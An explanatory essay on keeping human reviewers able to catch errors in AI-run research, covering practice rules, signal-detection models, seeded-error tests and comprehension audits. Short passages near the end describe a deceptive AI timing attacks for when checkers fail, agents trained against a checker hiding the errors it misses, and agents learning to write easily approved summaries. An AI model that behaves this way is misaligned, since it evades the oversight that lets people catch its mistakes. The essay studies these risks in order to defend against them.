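The evidence from pilots somewhat supports the reactor operators' minimum, because recent practice predicted skill better than long experience did. It doesn't show whether 56 hours is too little or more than enough. Plants could help answer that by comparing the annual operating test scores of operators who worked close to the minimum with those of operators who worked every week. The comparison would be fairer if something other than ability, such as a project elsewhere, had kept the first group away from the controls.

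### An illustration for a team that reviews AI-run experiments

A team that reviews AI-run experiments could adopt the same three elements: minimum practice, a periodic unaided test, and a supervised return. The version below is illustrative, and no company is known to use it. Its numbers are assumptions chosen to show roughly how demanding such a rule would be.

Suppose 20 researchers approve the results of experiments that agents have run. Every 90 days, each spends three working days (24 hours) on research without AI. Casner's pilots had more trouble with thinking skills than with hand control, so the researchers spend most of this time practising judgement. A reviewer takes the raw results of an agent's experiment, without the agent's summary, and writes down what they show and what could be wrong. She then compares her conclusions with the agent's and with those of a colleague who did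 the same exercise. The comparisons give her feedback, which the Polish doctors may have lacked on the days when they worked without AI. Once a year, she instead uses the three days to design and run a small experiment herself.

Twice a year, the reviewers take an eight-hour test without AI. They read ten short research reports, five sound and five with planted errors. Somebody outside the team chooses new kinds of error each time so that nobody can prepare for them. The reviewers get separate marks for noticing that something is wrong and for tracing it to its cause, and they lose marks for rejecting sound reports.

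Five errors are too few to judge one person reliably. If all the errors were equally hard, a reviewer who normally catches 80% of them would catch two or fewer in about one test in 17, and one who normally catches 40% would catch three or more in nearly a third of tests. The team should therefore retest someone before acting on a poor result. The team's overall detection rate would be much more reliable. Twenty people taking two tests a year would face 200 seeded errors, enough to measure an 80% detection rate to within about 6 percentage points.

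A reviewer who misses the minimum, or does badly on both a test and a retest, would stop approving work alone. To regain that authority, she would spend 40 hours reviewing the kind of project she will judge, alongside a colleague who has stayed in practice. The same would apply after a long leave or a move to a different research area, much as a reactor operator's licence covers only one plant. Newcomers would need far longer because they would be learning the skill for the first time.

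| Cost | Researcher hours a year |
|---|---|
| Practice: 20 people, 24 hours, four times | 1,920 |
| Tests: 20 people, 8 hours, twice | 320 |
| Writing and marking the tests | 200 |
| Supervised return: 4 people, 40 hours each, plus 20 hours of a colleague's time | 240 |
| Total | 2,680 |

If a full-time researcher works 1,840 hours a year, the rule would take 7.3% of the team's time, or about one and a half of its 20 people. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers, that is roughly $400,000 a year. Matching the reactor operators' 56 hours a quarter would take 12% of the team's time for the practice alone. The cost would be lower if the practice used experiments the team had to review anyway. A company could also set the minimum amount of practice by deciding what share of errors its reviewers must catch and estimating how much practice that requires.

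A team of three could hardly justify spending 200 hours writing and marking tests, but several companies could share the tests if they kept the reports out of the training data of the agents whose work the reviewers judge.

Enforcement would be harder than for reactor operators, whose rules come from an outside regulator that can withdraw a licence. A company that wrote its own rule could waive it in the week before a release, when reviewers would be busiest and their judgement would matter most. To make waivers harder, the company could report the number of waivers to someone outside it and require a named manager to sign each one, as a reactor's authorised representative must certify an operator's return.

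The material would also go out of date much faster. A reactor operator can practise for years on a simulator of the same plant, whereas the agents and the experiments they run change every few months. A reviewer could become very good at finding the errors of last year's agents. Keeping the tests current would mean collecting real mistakes from recent agents, which requires reviewers skilled enough to catch them. The 200 hours allowed for writing and marking could be far too few.

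## A model of how much checking skill an organisation keeps

The practice hours in the illustrative rule for 20 reviewers were guesses. To base them on the share of errors that reviewers must catch without AI, a company would first need to know how much skill that takes. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) gives a way to calculate this. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, and Eric Gan, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, model an organisation whose staff check work alongside an automated checker that sometimes becomes unavailable. The checker may break down, or the work may change so much that nobody knows whether the checker still covers it.

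In this model, a better checker can leave an organisation less able to cope without it. The managers foresee the loss of skill and accept it, whereas the Finnish accounting firm became dependent through complacency.

### What a reviewer's skill adds to a checker

A reviewer can use simple tests that anyone could run, her own expertise, and the checker. Once she catches most errors, more evidence of any kind helps her less. If a good checker exposes nearly every error, further training will change few of her decisions, although it would change many if the checker were down.

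Gan and Gan quantify this with signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology for measuring how well people tell two kinds of thing apart. In this model, each report gives a reviewer some level of suspicion, which varies around one average for sound reports and a higher average for flawed ones. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). A reviewer with a d′ of 0 is guessing, and one with a d′ of 3 seldom confuses the two kinds.

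Nobody can see these impressions, but a test with known answers gives an estimate of d′. The hit rate is the share of flawed reports that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound reports that she flags by mistake. Then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z turns a share into a position on the bell curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.1) is −1.28.

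Independent sources of evidence add up when d′ is squared:

d′² = B + K + G

Here B is what a person without special training could detect, K is what human expertise adds, and G is what the checker adds, which is 0 when the checker is unavailable. Gan and Gan set B at 0.25. If the organisation accepts false alarms on 5% of sound reports, it catches this share of errors:

share caught = Φ(d′ − 1.645)

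where Φ turns a position on the bell curve back into a share. The table uses these formulas to show what happens when the organisation raises K from 2 to 3.

| Checker | Errors caught with K = 2 | Errors caught with K = 3 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (G = 0) | 44.2% | 56.3% | 12 |
| Weak (G = 2.25) | 68.3% | 75.8% | 7.5 |
| Intermediate (G = 6.25) | 89.8% | 92.5% | 2.7 |
| Strong (G = 16) | 99.6% | 99.7% | 0.1 |

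In symbols, let m be the share of errors missed. Extra skill lowers m, so ∂m/∂K is negative. As the checker improves, this effect shrinks towards zero, which means that

∂²m / ∂K∂G > 0

Gan and Gan show that this quantity has the same sign as d′² − a·d′ + 1, where a is the cut-off set by the accepted false-alarm rate. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the cut-off is 1.645 and the expression equals (d′ − 0.82)² + 0.32, which is always positive. So at that rate, a better checker always lowers the value of extra skill while the checker works.

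The result can fail if the organisation accepts false alarms on fewer than about 2.3% of sound reports, because a is then above 2 and the expression can be negative. Under such a strict limit, a reviewer with little evidence can hardly flag anything, and a weak checker may give her enough evidence for her expertise to help. With a 1% limit, raising K from 0 to 1 increases detection by 8.0 percentage points without a checker and by 9.1 with a very weak one (G = 1). At that limit, the result fails only where detection is below about 29%. If the checker and basic tests catch at least half of the errors without any expert, the result holds however strict the limit is.

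Some tools also make expertise more valuable in ways the formula leaves out. A checker that lists 50 possible problems is more useful to a reviewer who can tell which are real. An organisation could test for this by measuring reviewers with and without the checker, to see whether it adds more to d′² for stronger reviewers than for weaker ones.

### A simulated organisation with a better checker

An organisation has checking skill K. A share q of it survives to the next period, and practice and training add an amount u, so the next period's skill is qK + u. The organisation adds skill until the last unit costs as much as the harm it is expected to prevent. A better automated checker leaves less harm for human skill to prevent while the checker is working, so the organisation trains its staff less.

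Gan and Gan simulated this with invented numbers. They assume that skill fades by 15% a period, that the checker is unavailable a fifth of the time, in spells averaging about eight periods, and that the organisation bears all the harm from missed errors. Nobody has measured the outcomes in the table in a real organisation. Each row starts after the checker has been available for a long time.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Human skill (K) | Caught while the checker works | Caught when it first fails | Caught ten periods later |
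|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

With the strong checker instead of the weak one, detection rises from 86.8% to 99.3% while the checker works, but falls from 75.0% to 21.5% when it first fails. People with no special training would catch 12.6%. The organisation starts retraining at once, and after ten periods the gap between the strong and weak rows is only 6 points. This recovery assumes that training works as well with hardly any experts left as with many. The Finnish accountants needed about two years, with help from consultants.

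Over a long run that includes the interruptions, the organisation with the strong checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the organisation with the weak checker, and its total costs are less than half as high, so it has chosen well by its own standards. During interruptions, however, it misses 41.3% of errors and the other misses 23.0%. A software firm can probably accept missing more errors during interruptions in exchange for missing fewer overall, but an AI developer that approves one dangerous system during an interruption may not be able to make up for it with better decisions at other times.

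An organisation that bears only part of the harm keeps even less skill. With the intermediate checker, if the organisation bears 30% of the harm, skill falls from 2.46 to 0.57, and detection at the start of an interruption falls from 50% to 23%. An AI company that released a dangerous system would probably bear only part of the damage, so this version of the model may be closer to its real incentives.

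A checker's average availability is also a poor guide to how much skill an organisation needs. A checker that is down every fifth day and one that is down for ten weeks a year have similar availability, but only the second gives the organisation time to rebuild skill during an interruption. When interruptions are long, the simulated benefit of a first unit of skill is 1.98 while the checker works and 4.38 once it is down. The organisation therefore has the least reason to train while the checker works, which is when training could be finished before the next failure.

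*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models the same choice, but treats skill as something a firm needs when AI fails. More reliable AI therefore makes the skill less likely to be used. In Gan and Gan's model, skill also helps while the checker works, so a more accurate checker can lead the firm to keep less skill even if the checker breaks down as often as before.

### Why a promise to retrain is no reserve

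A company that accepts a low level of skill and plans to retrain its reviewers if the checker fails can miss its detection target while it waits for the training to take effect. Gan and Gan show this with a small example, using different invented numbers from those in the simulation. Suppose the company needs a skill level of 1 to meet its target, loses 10% of its skill each period, and needs four periods before new training starts to count. If it has exactly 1 when the checker fails, its skill falls to 0.90, then 0.81, then 0.729, and it misses the target on the next three decisions.

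To cover all four decisions, it needs a starting stock of 1/0.9³, or 1.372. That stock falls to 1.235, 1.111 and finally 1.000 just before the new training arrives. The exponent is 3 because only three periods of loss occur before the last decision that the old stock must cover. In general, with a delay of L periods and a survival rate q, the company must hold

required skill ÷ q^(L−1)

The reserve grows quickly with the delay. If training took twelve periods to count, the company would need about 3.2 times the required skill.

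Suppose an alignment team wants its reviewers to catch 70% of flawed reports while wrongly flagging 10% of sound ones. That takes a d′ of 1.81, or a skill level K of about 3.0 after subtracting the 0.25 that untrained people have. With a monthly loss of 10% and four months of training, the team needs a K of about 4.1 on the day the checker fails. Reviewers at that level would catch about 79% of flawed reports. A team whose reviewers barely met a 70% standard would fall below it within a month.

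Training already under way reduces the reserve the team needs. If new reviewers were due to add 0.1 in each of the next three periods, they would exactly replace the 10% loss, and a starting stock of 1 would be enough. Reviewing by hand during the interruption might also maintain skill, in which case 1.372 would be more than necessary. A hiring plan that nobody has acted on makes no difference to the first four decisions.

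### Building a test from seeded errors

An organisation can apply this arithmetic only if it knows how good its reviewers are without the checker. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, notes that developers often name a "human in the loop" as a safeguard without saying how they track that person's accuracy.

Natural errors are hard to use for testing because nobody knows how many there are. The organisation can instead plant known errors in some of the reports it has already verified, and leave the others unchanged to count false alarms. For AI-produced research, Gan and Gan suggest planting a wrong sign, an unsuitable statistical test, or leakage between training and test data, which lets a model see the answers in advance.

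Two recent benchmarks for AI reviewers show how to build such a test, and the same methods would work for people. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The AI reviewers found nearly all the errors in his first set, so he made harder ones by deleting information, such as the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 astrophysics and machine-learning papers and classed them as subtle, clear or blatant. They put at most four in any copy, to keep the papers realistic, and used clean copies to measure false alarms.

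### Did the reviewers get worse?

Suppose an alignment team gives its reviewers 100 flawed and 100 sound experiment reports, with no AI to help. The illustrative team of 20 could cover these in one round if each person read five of each kind and no two people read the same report. They catch 70 of the flawed reports and raise 10 false alarms:

d′ = z(0.70) − z(0.10) = 0.52 + 1.28 ≈ 1.81

Six months later, after the team has introduced an automated checker, the reviewers take a new test of the same kind. They catch 55 and again raise 10 false alarms, so d′ is 0.13 + 1.28, or about 1.41, which is 0.40 lower than before.

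Both scores include luck. Schwarz (2021), in *The conditional approach to evaluating detection performance*, describes the usual way to estimate how much. If H is the hit rate, F the false-alarm rate, and φ the height of the bell curve at a given point, then with n₁ flawed and n₀ sound reports

(standard error)² = H(1 − H) / (n₁ φ(z(H))²) + F(1 − F) / (n₀ φ(z(F))²)

For the first test this gives a variance of 0.017 + 0.029 and a standard error of 0.22. For the second it gives a variance of 0.016 + 0.029 and a standard error of 0.21. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of all four terms, about 0.30. The fall of 0.40 is 1.3 times that, and its 95% interval runs from a loss of about 1.0 to a gain of about 0.2, so the test cannot yet show a loss of skill or rule one out.

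The drop from 70 hits to 55 is probably too big to be luck, but reviewers could be catching fewer errors either because they have become worse at seeing them or because they have become more reluctant to flag anything. Reluctance would also lower their false-alarm rate. They raised 10 false alarms both times, but with only 100 sound reports, their true rate could have been 13% in the first test and 7% in the second. Because d′ depends on both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, uncertainty in either one makes d′ uncertain too.

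Looking only at hits can also make reviewers seem to have improved when they haven't. If the reviewers had caught 85 flawed reports in the second test and raised 25 false alarms, their d′ would have been 1.71. They would have caught 15 more flawed reports than before without being any better at telling sound work from flawed.

The team would need about 450 flawed and 450 sound reports in each test to have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall of 0.40. Extra sound reports help most when the false-alarm rate is low, and they take less work to prepare because nobody has to plant flaws in them. The team could also pool several rounds. Schwarz gives an example of a test of one person with 14 items of each kind. The standard error is 0.50, and the interval runs from almost no ability to a very good score.

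With more data, the same scores would show how fast skill fades. Taken at face value, the two results mean that the reviewers kept about 57% of their expertise after six months, a loss of about 9% a month. That would be close to the 10% in the retraining example, but the current data are also consistent with no loss.

Testing the checker alone on the same reports can reveal automation bias. Suppose reviewers alone have a d′ of 1.81 and the checker alone has a d′ of 2.0. If their evidence is independent, their combined d′ should be the square root of 1.81² + 2.0², or about 2.7, which means catching about 92% of errors at a 10% false-alarm rate. If reviewers using the checker reach a d′ of only 2.1, they catch about 79% at the same false-alarm rate. Either they and the checker notice the same things, or the reviewers ignore their own evidence when the checker finds nothing.

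### Where a test differs from the job

Half of the test reports are flawed, but the share may be much smaller in real work, and people often miss things they rarely see. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, when targets appear in a tenth of images or fewer, untrained searchers can miss 40% or more of them. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes studies in which both hits and false alarms fell as targets became rare, which suggests that people became more reluctant to report a target. A team using this test may therefore measure its reviewers' d′ fairly well but overestimate the share of errors they catch at work.

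Airports deal with this by testing screeners on the job. Software adds a fake gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a real bag, tells the screener straight away when she spots it, and records her performance. An alignment team could plant errors in some of the reports its reviewers get each week, as long as it removed them before anyone used the results.

Planted errors may also improve performance, but only for similar errors. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for a rare letter T among similar shapes, and they missed fewer when the researchers added known targets and gave feedback. When students looked for both T and O, the benefit depended on how often each letter appeared among the added targets. Reviewers who regularly meet planted statistical mistakes might get better at catching those without getting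 better at noticing a missing control experiment.

The formula for d′ also assumes that suspicion varies as much for flawed reports as for sound ones. *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* compared d′ with corrected measures in 11 datasets on visual detection and found that d′ was 29% to 36% too high on average. The overestimate was larger for people who were stricter about saying yes, so a change in strictness could look like a change in skill. If reviewers also rated their confidence in each judgement, the team could check the assumption and use a corrected measure.

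Even a perfect test of skill would not show that the checker had caused a decline. To isolate its effect, Gan and Gan propose introducing the checker to teams in random order and testing everyone repeatedly without it. The Polish colonoscopy study compared performance only before and after AI was introduced, so it could not separate lost skill from other changes.

### If AI checkers keep improving

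Many people in AI development would question the need to maintain human checking skill. If AI checkers are already good and improving fast, a company could use the practice hours to improve them further and let the human skill decline.

This view has considerable support. In Litvak's benchmark, GPT-5.5 caught 71 of the 100 planted errors for about 30 cents a paper. In Zubeldia and colleagues' benchmark, the best system for astrophysics caught 71% of the errors in that field, a different system caught 81% in machine learning, and most systems raised few false alarms. Neither benchmark tested human reviewers on the same errors, but *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared people with an AI on fact-checking. The AI judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, whereas people judged 75.1% correctly on their own and 80.6% by majority vote. *Some Simple Economics of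 AGI* (2026) adds that human checking produces data for training better AI, so skilled reviewers help make themselves dispensable. Gan and Gan's simulation also supports the objection, since the organisation with the strongest checker misses the fewest errors overall.

Jain and colleagues' AI was more accurate than people on average, but on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time and people 71.3%. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Showing the people the AI's search results, but not its verdicts, raised it to 91.3%. The people were paid online participants with no special training in fact-checking, so experts might add more. The gains are small, though, and a newer AI would probably leave fewer sentences on which people do better.

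Adding more AI checkers may help less than it seems, because AI systems often make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three AI models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that mistakes become more alike as models improve.

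If two equally good checkers were as closely correlated as those forecasters, the second would add only about 13% of the evidence that an independent one would. At a 10% false-alarm rate, a human reviewer who caught 39% of errors and made independent mistakes would add as much evidence as a correlated second checker that caught 93%, where both figures are what each would catch on their own. Nobody has measured how independent people and AI checkers are when they review research, and reviewers who learn the field from AI may become less independent over time.

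Litvak's systems together caught 93 of the 100 errors, which looks more encouraging, but he counted an error as caught if any system mentioned it and did not check whether their other comments were right. GPT-5.5 found 71 of the errors but made 512 comments on the ten papers, and somebody would have to decide which of its other comments were right. A vote among models may not settle this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that at least one was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

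An organisation also needs people to find out how good a checker is. For *To Err Is Human* (2025), researchers ran an AI checker on published AI papers, examined by hand the 316 possible mistakes it had found in 60 of them, and confirmed 263.

The objection is therefore strong for errors that a checker demonstrably finds, and a company can reasonably stop practising how to find those. The company would do better to spend the saved hours on cases where the checker is unsure and on errors the checker misses.

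### When the reserve can be small or zero

How much human skill an organisation needs depends on what else it has when the checker fails. To catch 90% of errors at a 5% false-alarm rate, it needs a d′ of 1.645 + 1.282, or 2.93, which makes d′² about 8.6. Subtracting the untrained baseline of 0.25 gives a K of 8.3, more than three times the K of the organisation with the intermediate checker in the simulation.

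A second independent checker reduces the required reserve. If it supplies 6.25, the organisation needs a K of only about 2.1, and if it supplies 8.3 or more, the organisation needs no reserve. But the second checker has to keep working when the first one fails. Two checkers built on the same company's model could go down in the same outage, and two that rely on the same faulty reference material would miss the same errors.

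The reserve can also be zero if the decision can safely wait until the checker is back or newly trained reviewers are ready. An alignment team can usually postpone an analysis for a month. A release decision can also wait if the company accepts the delay. But a team watching for misbehaviour in a system in public use can wait only if the company suspends the system.

As a middle course between waiting and carrying on as normal, the organisation can hold back more work. In the simulation, raising the accepted false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% increases detection at the start of an interruption from 21.5% to 50.6% for the organisation with the strong checker. A research team would then have to rerun or re-examine a fifth of its sound experiments, which it might manage for a few weeks.

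### Errors where the checker is blind

Gan and Gan assume that errors are equally common whether or not the checker works. If a change, such as a move to a new kind of experiment, both disables the checker and causes mistakes, an organisation that planned for the average error rate will have kept too little skill.

A working checker can also have blind spots. Every system in Litvak's benchmark missed the same seven errors, all of them omissions. For one of these, Litvak had deleted a paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. An alignment agent that left out a failed run would create a similar gap. When David Africa reviewed the agent-written persona paper, he noticed that a control model was missing.

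For errors of this kind, G is zero even while the checker is running, so the organisation depends entirely on its people without knowing it. Suppose the weak and the strong checker are blind to the same errors. In the simulated figures, the organisation with the strong checker misses 0.7% of ordinary errors and 78.5% of blind-spot errors, while the organisation with the weak checker misses 13.2% of ordinary errors and 25.0% of blind-spot errors. If one error in ten falls in the blind spot, the strong checker's organisation still misses fewer in total, about 8.5 in 100 compared with 14.4. It misses more once about one error in five falls there.

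If developers train agents against a checker, the errors that remain would tend to be ones the checker misses, because it removes the others. Reviewers may not sense that anything is wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes introduced a fault. They readily noticed faults that made a visible check fail, but when the checks passed, they often missed the fault and remained highly confident.

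An AI system trying to deceive its reviewers could also choose when to do so. In AI control, a set of methods for using AI systems that may be working against their developers, a weaker trusted model picks suspicious outputs for people to audit. Gan and Gan point out that such schemes assume an audit always reveals an attack, when the result depends on the auditor's skill. A company could guard against a well-timed attempt by holding its reserve at all times, but catching nearly every attempt this way is expensive. Detecting 99% during an interruption would take a K of 15.5 at a 5% false-alarm rate, about six times what the intermediate organisation holds.

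Even if the team held a reserve, an attacker could choose a kind of error that reviewers had never practised on. The team could add errors that the checker has missed to its seeded tests, but it would learn of most of these only when people found them without the checker's help.

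## Proposals that make researchers show they understand AI-produced work

Ronald Bodkin (an independent researcher), Bahrad Sokhansanj (Institute for Law and AI) and Gillian Hadfield (Johns Hopkins University) propose that AI companies undergo comprehension audits. An independent expert picks a piece of work and has the people responsible explain it in person, without AI supplying the answers. If they can't, the company stops releasing anything that depends on that work until they can. Seeded tests check whether reviewers can find errors in reports prepared for the purpose, whereas these audits check whether people understand work they have actually approved, such as an experiment that agents designed, ran and wrote up.

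### Choosing the work and calling the meeting

Auditors examine one contribution at a time. A contribution is a piece of work with a single purpose, such as an experiment and its conclusions, a new dataset, or a change to how a company trains its models. It may involve hundreds of agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is accountable for all of it, however much of it AI did.

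The auditors would work inside the company for months, with access to its code, plans and experiment records, and could do a limited number of audits each quarter. They would choose some contributions at random, so that the results show a trend, and others because the work is important or because signs suggest that nobody looked at it closely, such as a team's output tripling while its review comments decline. They would then read the design documents, code, results and decision records without telling the team. They could use AI to navigate the material, but would have to understand the work well enough to justify their own judgement. They could drop a contribution that looks low-risk and write down why, unless they had picked it at random.

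The auditors notify the team only at that point, and the meeting follows too soon for anyone to learn the work from scratch. The company decides who attends, but the auditors can call in other people who played a real part. The meeting resembles a thesis defence and lasts up to 90 minutes. The auditors ask what the work does, why the team designed it that way and how it fails. They repeat the answers back and follow up on anything vague. Team members may use software, including AI, to find and display a file, but not to analyse it or compose a reply. Anyone who learned something after approving the work has to say so, because the audit concerns what people knew when they approved it.

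### What the team has to know

Bodkin and colleagues require different depths of understanding for different aspects of the work.

| Depth required | Aspects of the contribution |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Architecture and design; how the software behaves; the process and decisions behind it |
| Good familiarity | Key findings; analysis of the results |
| Limited | What happens inside the model; root causes of its behaviour |

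Under the bottom row, contributors need only understand models as well as the rest of the industry does, which addresses the objection that nobody can explain why a large model behaves as it does. Bodkin and colleagues defend the tiers as normal practice in research led by people. The middle row is still harder to accept for alignment research, because it requires less understanding of the findings and analysis, which safety decisions rest on, than of the code.

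The team passes or fails as a group, and for each important aspect, at least one member must be able to answer questions about it. When an expert leaves, the people who keep building on her work must master it themselves, within about two months for an important system.

A team passes if it shows acceptable understanding of everything the auditors examined. It passes conditionally if its only gap in understanding is in a less critical part, and a manager then has a deadline to close it. It fails if it has even one critical gap. After a failure, the team stops developing the contribution, and the company pauses the release of every system that depends on it, even for internal use. Both halts last until the auditors confirm that the team has closed the gap. A unit that keeps failing loses its authority to release anything and has to withdraw the affected releases. Teams can appeal to a review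 board, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal. A team that misses the meeting faces the same halts until it attends.

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grades with two invented cases, which an AI model drafted and they edited. In one, agents had written about 70% of a program that trains a model under many settings, scores each run and passes the best model to other teams. The team lead explained the design well. When an auditor asked what happens to a run that stops early, he said the program leaves it out of the ranking. A colleague opened the code and found that it fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. A crashed run could therefore outrank completed runs on tests it never reached, and nobody knew whether this had happened. The team failed, although people had reviewed every change and the automated tests had passed.

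In the other case, an engineer saw one benchmark swing by six points, ran it again with a new random seed on a different machine, and reported the normal result he got. He could not say what had caused the swing or justify discarding the earlier run. His team passed, with recommendations, because he knew what he had done and what he hadn't established.

### How many audits it takes

Suppose a share f of a company's contributions would fail an audit. An auditor who picks one at random finds a sound one with probability 1 − f, and n audits in a row all come out sound with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to at least p and solving for n gives

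n ≥ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − f)

With a 25% failure rate and a 99% target, the formula gives −4.605 / −0.2877 = 16.008, so the company needs 17 audits. Sixteen would give only a 98.998% chance. The first three rows below match the figures that Bodkin and colleagues publish, and the last applies the formula to a rarer problem.

| Share of contributions that would fail | 50% chance of finding one | 90% chance | 99% chance |
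|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |

Seventeen audits a quarter would quickly expose a company where nobody understands 25% of the work. If the failure rate were 5%, reaching the 99% target at the same pace would take more than five quarters, and at 1% it would take almost seven years.

Auditors can find failures with fewer audits if they target the work most likely to fail. Suppose 5% of all contributions would fail an audit, but 30% would fail among the tenth that show warning signs such as thin review. Auditing 13 contributions from that tenth would give a 99% chance of finding a failure, while random auditing would take 90. This depends on the warning signs predicting failure that well, which nobody has tested. Targeted audits also can't show how common failures are across the company, so Bodkin and colleagues would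 report them separately from the random ones.

A clean audit record is weaker evidence than it seems. If 17 random audits all passed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 16%, at 95% confidence. That limit assumes that failures are independent, so 17 audits of one team's work might provide little more evidence than a single audit.

### Fewer comments on longer changes

One argument for audits is that people already review work less closely. Bodkin and colleagues studied this in open-source AI projects, using pull requests (proposed code changes) from 2,135 repositories belonging to 224 organisations. They compared the first three months of 2024, before coding agents were widely used, with October 2025 to June 2026. They counted only reviews within eight weeks of submission, so that recent and older changes had equal time to receive comments.

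They counted a change as AI-assisted if it had a coding tool's automatic signature, came from an agent's account or had a branch name of the kind agents create. By the second quarter of 2026, about 17% of changes had at least one of these traces. The true share must be higher, since many tools leave no trace.

| | Early 2024 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes reviewed by a person: no trace of AI | 77–78% | 79% |
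| Changes reviewed by a person: trace of AI | none detected | 71% |
| Changes reviewed by a person: accounts submitting in bulk | about 50% | 20% |
| Comments per thousand lines: no trace of AI | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Comments per thousand lines: trace of AI | none detected | 1.4 |

People still reviewed most changes, apart from those submitted in bulk, but they wrote far fewer comments per line, and much of that drop came from changes getting longer. Based on the published totals, the average reviewed change in early 2024 had about 370 lines and drew 1.45 comments. In June 2026, the average was about 600 lines for changes with no trace of AI and 770 for changes with one, and both kinds drew 1.1 comments. Comments per change fell by about a quarter, and comments per line fell by more than half.

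The data don't show that AI caused this. Comments per line fell almost as steeply on changes with no trace of AI, which could be due to undetected AI use, busier reviewers or automated checkers handling minor points. When Bodkin and colleagues gave more weight to projects with more contributors, the gap in review rates between the two kinds of change disappeared. The fall for bulk accounts was also smaller, to about 40%, in projects that were active throughout.

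A comment count also doesn't measure understanding, because a reviewer can read every line and have nothing to add. Bodkin and colleagues call the decline "suggestive" and would use such figures only to decide where to audit. Open-source volunteers may also behave differently from staff at an AI company. The software-analytics company Faros AI, cited by the technology publisher O'Reilly, found that pull requests merged without any review by people or agents rose by 31.3%. The steady review rates in open-source AI may therefore not hold elsewhere.

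### How little understanding is too little

A company that halts releases because a team understands too little has to decide how much understanding is enough. *Position: Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding* (Lin, Ge and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Cognitive Integrity Threshold, the least understanding that a person in a given role must keep for their oversight to be meaningful while AI assists them.

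The threshold doesn't require hands-on skill. A software developer may forget a language's syntax, but she has to know which conditions the program must always satisfy, how it can fail and what its design was meant to achieve. Lin and colleagues say she must be able to check a result, reconstruct how it came about and recognise when the system is working outside the conditions it can handle. They distinguish falling below the threshold from automation bias, since a reviewer who rarely defers to AI today could still gradually fall below it if she never has to reconstruct how a result came about.

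They expect oversight to collapse suddenly instead of declining in step with skill. As long as the AI works, its output hides what people no longer know, so tests pass and decisions look sensible. When something unusual happens, nobody can work out which assumption failed. They also argue that more accurate AI makes this worse, because people learn by correcting failures and have fewer to correct.

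Lin and colleagues support these claims with other people's research and report no measurements of their own. Skill may decline gradually even if the loss becomes visible suddenly. In Gan and Gan's formula, the share of errors a reviewer catches falls smoothly as her expertise falls, and the Finnish accountants lost their skill over years before the trouble appeared within months. But a long chain of reasoning could produce something like a sudden collapse. If tracing a fault takes five steps and a reviewer gets each one right 95% of the time, she succeeds 77% of the time, but if her success on each step drops to 80%, she succeeds only 33% of the time.

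If the decline is smooth, the threshold is a chosen cutoff, and a company has to justify how many errors it is willing to let through. If the decline becomes abrupt at some point, the company should stay well above that point, since a small further loss could be disastrous. Nobody has yet quantified the threshold for any job. The audit's pass standard, that somebody on the team can answer every question about the important parts, could serve as a working version.

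### Asking for reasons at each approval

Audits would reach a few dozen pieces of work a year, but researchers who supervise agents approve far more than that every day. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a cycle in which tired reviewers approve work quickly, developers use the approvals as a training signal, and agents learn to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries that reviewers approve even faster. If this happens, a loss of evaluative skill would harm the next generation of agents as well as the current review.

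They want software to interrupt this with questions. Before a consequential step, the reviewer would have to answer a question like "what assumption does this approval rest on?" or say what evidence would change her mind. The software could also make her record her own view before showing her the agent's recommendation. Mitchell and colleagues add measures for the organisation: regular work without AI, planted errors that trigger a break or retraining when a reviewer misses them, and a rule that nobody should give an approval they benefit from.

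If a prompt appears fifty times a day, reviewers may paste in a stock answer or have an AI write one. An auditor can ask follow-up questions more easily in a meeting than through a text box. Mitchell and colleagues also propose measuring how long people spend on reviews and how often they disagree with the agent. They warn that this is workplace surveillance and that reviewers may game the numbers, such as by leaving a page open. They cite early evidence that people may dislike systems that reduce overreliance on AI, which gives companies a reason not to build them.

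Another objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise as they unfold. They also doubt that people have time to adapt when agents change so quickly. The difference between the tools is real, but their position paper reports no trial of the package they recommend.

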